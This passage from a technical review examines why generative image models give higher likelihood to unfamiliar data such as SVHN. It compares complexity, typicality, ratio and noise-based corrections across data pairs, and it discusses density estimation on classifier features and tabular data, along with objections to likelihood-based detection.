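Published results for the corrections come from different models and different data pairs, which makes them hard to compare. Kim and Yoon computed five of them with the same model, a ResFlow, on five data pairs and their reversals. The complexity score uses PNG, and the ratio uses a background model with a corruption rate of 20%. The shell and two-sided scores are the two typicality scores, based on distance from the Gaussian shell and from the average log-likelihood. The mixture is Osada and colleagues' combination of complexity and noise density. These are the AUROCs:

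| Data pair | Likelihood | Complexity | Shell | Two-sided | Ratio | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.934 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.923 | 0.878 | 0.795 | 0.855 |
| CelebA to SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.405 |
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.207 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.849 |
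| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.993 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.990 |
| SVHN to CelebA | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.597 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 0.685 |
| MNIST to FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.006 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 0.992 |

All five corrections fix detection on CIFAR-10 to SVHN and CIFAR-100 to SVHN. But each also scores below 0.5 on at least one other pair, and on MNIST to FashionMNIST, three of them ruin a detector that needed little correction.

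Plain likelihood scores a surprising 0.880 on FashionMNIST to MNIST, a pair that Kim and Yoon list among the known failures. The choice of flow probably doesn't explain this, since their Glow also ranks the pair correctly (0.736), while Schirrmeister and colleagues' convolutional Glow scored 0.15. Kim and Yoon enlarged the grey pictures to 32×32 pixels and copied the single channel into three, which may have changed how predictable the two kinds of picture are. Whatever the cause, this row is weak evidence of how well the corrections repair the old failure.

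### What each score subtracts

A flow trained on MNIST nearly always gives a garment lower likelihood than a digit, as the threshold rule requires. But a garment usually makes a larger PNG file too, and the complexity score counts that in the garment's favour. The garment looks more familiar than the digit whenever

$$L(\text{garment}) - L(\text{digit}) > \log_2 p(\text{digit}) - \log_2 p(\text{garment})$$

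where $L$ is now the file size in bits for the whole image. An AUROC of 0.341 means that this happens in about two-thirds of comparisons. The correction has the right sign for SVHN, where the unfamiliar pictures are the simpler ones. Here they are the more complicated ones, and the correction is larger than the evidence it is correcting.

The same inequality explains why the ratio fails, if the left-hand side is now the background model's log-likelihood lead for the digit. An AUROC of 0.087 means that in 91% of comparisons the background model gave the digit a larger lead than the model trained on clean digits did. Kim and Yoon used one corruption rate for every data set, whereas Ren and colleagues tuned theirs and had already found that some rates pushed the AUROC on NotMNIST below 0.5.

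The two-sided score fails when CIFAR-10 is the training set and CelebA is the unfamiliar set, as it did for Serrà and colleagues, because CelebA portraits have likelihoods closer to the average than many CIFAR-10 images do. The mixture has a similar weakness, since it gives its highest density to images with ordinary values of both quantities.

The shell score leaves out the volume term. Its AUROC for telling MNIST from FashionMNIST is 0.006, so digits almost always land farther from the sphere than clothing does, even though the flow was trained on digits. This supports Nalisnick and colleagues' suspicion that training does not make the noise vectors properly Gaussian.

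Kim and Yoon repeated the comparison with Glow, and the failures moved to other pairs:

| Data pair | Complexity, ResFlow | Complexity, Glow | Ratio, ResFlow | Ratio, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to FashionMNIST | 0.341 | 0.971 | 0.087 | 0.988 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.527 | 0.964 | 0.108 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-100 | 0.989 | 0.602 | 0.942 | 0.140 |
| SVHN to CelebA | 0.998 | 0.616 | 0.996 | 0.155 |
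| CelebA to SVHN | 0.800 | 0.974 | 0.446 | 0.855 |

The PNG files are the same for both flows, so the changes in the complexity columns must come from the flows. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of at least 0.979 with both flows on the first four pairs. At that level AUROC is nearly saturated and doesn't show how many bits separate the two data sets, but the size of that gap determines whether a subtraction does any harm. A user can't measure the gap from familiar images alone.

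The two-sided score's performance also depends on the flow model. On CIFAR-10 to SVHN, it reached 0.887 with ResFlow but 0.493 with Glow, which is no better than guessing.

### JPEG-corrected rankings

AUROC measures only how a score ranks images from one data set against those from another. Lu and colleagues examined how a corrected score ranks images within a single data set. Following Serrà and colleagues, they combined Glow's log-likelihood with JPEG size and ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the result. The ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with small JPEG size, and it correlated with the likelihood rankings of PixelCNN++ (0.98), the diffusion model (0.86) and iGPT (0.77). Lu and colleagues conclude that a correction can change how a score ranks two data sets against each other without removing its tendency to rank simple images higher.

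That is plausible, but 0.96 is suspiciously high. Subtracting the effect of file size should weaken the correlation with file size, yet none of the uncorrected models in the same comparison has a correlation that strong (PixelCNN++ comes closest, at 0.90). The correction may have had the wrong sign. Lu and colleagues define "JPEG complexity" as the negative of the file size, so larger values mean simpler images, and they label the corrected score "Glow+JPEG complexity". If they added the quantity as defined, they strengthened Glow's preference for simple images instead of weakening it. Or uncorrected Glow may follow JPEG size even more closely, and the correction was too small to matter. JPEG discards fine detail, which takes up most of the bits in a lossless code, so JPEG file sizes may vary too little to cancel Glow's preference.

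### Noise scaled by similarity

Kim and Yoon's own method adds noise rather than subtracting anything. It builds on their finding that faint noise on images of house numbers restores detection. A detector can't add noise only to the unfamiliar images, because it hasn't yet identified them, so a second network sets the amount for each image.

That network is ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It converts every training image into a feature vector, and the method clips unusually large values and stores the result. A test image goes through the same steps. Its similarity $\lambda$ is the highest cosine similarity between its vector and any stored one. The method then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

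$$\alpha\,(1 - \lambda), \qquad \alpha = 0.4$$

and uses the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score.

For example, an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise of about 10 grey levels, and one with a similarity of 0.7 gets about 31. Tripling the noise adds $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits per dimension to its entropy, which is more than SVHN's lead in the 2018 Glow. The extra noise can therefore reverse the ranking regardless of what the image shows.

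In a second version, the flow never receives the picture. Its input is only the noise, with $\alpha = 0.1$. The AUROCs with ResFlow were:

| Data pair | Likelihood | Picture plus noise | Noise alone | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
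| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| MNIST to FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The noise is informative because its scale encodes the similarity, although Kim and Yoon treat it as meaningless. They find it striking that the noise works so well, and conclude that entropy affects a flow's likelihoods more than image content does. An image supplies 3,072 independent noise values, enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 1.3%. As long as more noise means lower likelihood, the flow measures $\lambda$ precisely, and the detector can be almost as good as $\lambda$ itself, though it did not outperform $\lambda$ on any of the ten pairs.

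Removing the clipping step lowered the score of the version that keeps the picture from 0.992 to 0.954 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN and from 0.936 to 0.847 on CIFAR-100 to SVHN. Replacing ResFlow with Glow lowered the noise-only score on CIFAR-10 to SVHN by only 0.003.

Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat similarity alone. To check whether the flow contributes anything, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar images only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.76. On SVHN to CIFAR-10, the flow's likelihood of the noisy images then reached 0.816. The flow did add information, but the noise had removed most of what the likelihood could provide, since the same kind of flow had scored 0.997 on this pair without noise.

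The method's results are therefore good evidence that a classifier's features can detect house numbers. They are weak evidence about image likelihoods because they show only that noisier inputs get lower likelihood, which the faint-noise experiments had already established.

### Likelihood on learned features

If the features are what detects unfamiliar images, a density model could be trained on the features themselves. Kirichenko and colleagues did this in 2020 with EfficientNet, another classifier trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 1,792 numbers. They trained RealNVPs on these vectors and compared them with RealNVPs trained on pixels:

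| Data pair | AUROC, pixels | AUROC, features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA to SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN to CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The reversal disappears in every case, and detection is almost perfect except on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, where the likelihoods still overlap considerably.

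Diffusion models have since brought this approach to larger benchmarks. Ding and colleagues trained one on the features of ImageNet photographs and tested it on four other collections: varied web photographs, textures, plants and animals, and a set of images chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet. Their main rival was a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an image by its distance to the stored training features. Neither method uses labels at the detection stage. These are the AUROCs averaged over the four collections:

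| Network that supplies the features | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, a transformer trained as a classifier | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO, its predecessor | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50d, a convolutional classifier | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 0.638 | 0.666 |

With ViT, conditioning the diffusion model on the classifier's predicted class raised the average to 0.964, the best in that comparison. But the choice of features matters much more than the choice of detector. With MAE's features, the reversal returns on the collection of plants and animals, where likelihood scored 0.414 and nearest neighbours 0.480. MAE learns by reconstructing pixels, so its features may retain much of the low-level detail that the other networks discard.

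Ding and colleagues found the same dependence in medical images. With healthy tissue as the familiar data and tumours as the unfamiliar data, likelihood scored 0.894 on features from a large network trained on tissue images, but 0.613 on features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

Järve and colleagues obtained less consistent results with another diffusion model, trained on features from ResNet-18 classifiers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.933. The averages were 0.873 for datasets close to CIFAR-10 and 0.917 for more distant ones, while nearest neighbours did somewhat better, at 0.906 and 0.930. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet as the familiar data, the diffusion model's averages fell to 0.522 and 0.638, and a Gaussian with no correlations did better, at 0.709 and 0.772. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small to learn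 the distribution of 200 classes. Density estimation can therefore still be difficult when a model is trained on features.

### Likelihood on tables

In tables, each column already describes something meaningful, and neighbouring columns need not be related. Kim and colleagues tested likelihood on all 47 tables in ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection problems. They used NICE, an early flow whose coupling layers only shift values. Likelihood under NICE had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of 14 methods, with the next best at 0.836. A typicality test did worse than plain likelihood.

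Likelihood fell below 0.5 on only one table, yeast, where it scored 0.465. Eight of the 13 other methods also scored below 0.5 there, and the best reached 0.632, so the table seems hard for every kind of detector.

By Kim and colleagues' formal definition, none of the 47 tables shows the effect. The definition requires that most rival methods beat likelihood and that every one that does so wins by more than a set margin. This test is lenient, since a single rival that wins by less than that margin is enough to rule out the effect. But the finding doesn't depend on that leniency, because no rival beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table. In comparison, other detectors beat Glow by more than 0.8 when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

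Kim and colleagues give two reasons why tables are different. The first is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. They prove that if the unfamiliar data have sufficiently lower entropy, a lower bound on the likelihood gap falls in proportion to the number of dimensions. The theorem assumes the entropy condition that produces the reversal, so it explains why a reversal would be milder in a table, but not why there is usually none.

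The second reason is correlation. Strongly correlated data vary in few independent directions, so Kim and colleagues divided an estimate of the intrinsic dimension by the number of columns or pixel values. This ratio was at most 2% for four image collections (0.4% for CIFAR-10 and 0.2% for SVHN), but between 39% and 81% for the four tables they list. They also report that the ratio was below 50% for 82% of the 28 tables on which the flow did not place in the top two. Without the same figure for the other 19 tables, this doesn't show that a low ratio makes the flow do worse.

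### Which explanations predict these outcomes

Dimension alone cannot be the main cause. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that their features have more than half as many dimensions as the pictures. In the test on independent components, a RealNVP with only 30 components of the pixels still scored 0.314 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, while 1,792 features gave 0.733.

Strong correlation is not sufficient either. Kim and colleagues also tested their flow on image and text features from ADBench, where it beat six other deep methods on nine of ten data sets. The image features have 512 dimensions, but their estimated intrinsic dimension is only 23 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for SVHN. The ratio of intrinsic to total dimension is thus about 4%, which is higher than for pixels but about a tenth of the lowest ratio among the four tables.

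The account based on local pixel correlations fits best. It predicts that the reversal will fade when the input no longer consists mostly of small differences between neighbouring pixels, as it did with classifier features and tabular data. Kirichenko and colleagues ran their feature experiment to test this idea. The account also offers a reason for MAE's poor results.

Input complexity alone cannot explain the likelihood ranking. An image of a house number compresses equally well whether the density model is given its pixels or its features, yet the ranking changes. Low complexity must therefore raise likelihood through the representation, by reducing the number of bits needed to encode fine detail when the input includes it.

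The entropy explanation can accommodate both outcomes. Let $p$ be a model trained on data $P$ and $q$ a model of the same kind trained on data $Q$. Adding the average likelihood gaps in the two directions cancels the entropies:

$$\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,q)\big] + \big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)\big]$$

Each bracket measures how much better a data set's own model fits it than the other model does. The sum is normally positive, so at most one direction should fail on average, and it fails only if the entropy difference outweighs this specialization, as it often does with pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two tables of particle-physics measurements, with 15 and 50 columns, treating each class in turn as the familiar one. All four AUROCs were between 0.71 and 0.88, so specialization outweighed the entropy difference on both tables, whichever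 class was familiar. We can't tell from the identity in advance which term will be larger, and nobody measured the entropies of the features or the tables.

Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates likewise allows a new representation to change the ranking, but it gives no reason to expect an improvement. Applying the variance explanation would require the variances and correlations of the features, which Kirichenko and colleagues do not report.

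### The wrong-question objection

Li and colleagues object to using likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs, whether it is computed on pixels or on features. A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, but detection requires the probability that the input came from a different distribution. They argue that improving the first estimate does not guarantee an improvement in the second.

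They illustrate this with two Gaussians of standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for the familiar data and mean 2 for the unfamiliar data. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. It treats -2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although the unfamiliar data are almost entirely positive. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity makes the fit arbitrarily bad but raises the AUROC towards 0.921, the best possible value. A mean of -2 already achieves nearly all of this gain.

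The model that detects best here is an inaccurate model of the familiar data, and it does well because its error encodes where the unfamiliar data are. If the unfamiliar data had a mean of -2 instead, the same error would give an AUROC of about 0.08, far below chance, while the perfect model would still score 0.855. A defender of likelihood can therefore answer that the example shows the value of knowing the unfamiliar distribution, which users normally don't know. Every detector built from familiar data alone relies on some assumption about that distribution.

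Using density alone assumes that unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed, so the task becomes finding a space where they are. Järve and colleagues conjecture that a transformation to such a space always exists. This is easy to believe for a known continuous distribution, since converting values to percentiles makes any one-dimensional continuous distribution uniform. But constructing the transformation requires knowing the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, which is a version of Li and colleagues' point. In practice, the pretrained network serves as a guess at the transformation, and the benchmarks measure how well it works on the datasets they contain.

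A second reply is that better density models detect unfamiliar images better when they work on good features. Ding and colleagues trained many diffusion models with random settings on DINOv2 features, and those that fitted ImageNet more closely also separated it better from other collections. Li and colleagues had found the opposite on ResNet-50 features, where making a mixture of Gaussians worse improved detection. Järve and colleagues' diffusion model beat simpler estimators on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but lost to the plain Gaussian on ImageNet. Whether a better fit helps therefore depends on the features and the kind of model, and Ding and colleagues' trend comes from a single network.

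No density model can reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar images if their features overlap. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. It had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely, and a Gaussian model of the features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Larger networks trained on more varied images reduce the overlap, but slowly. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on examples of ImageNet images and a difficult set of images from outside ImageNet's classes. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was below 0.95.
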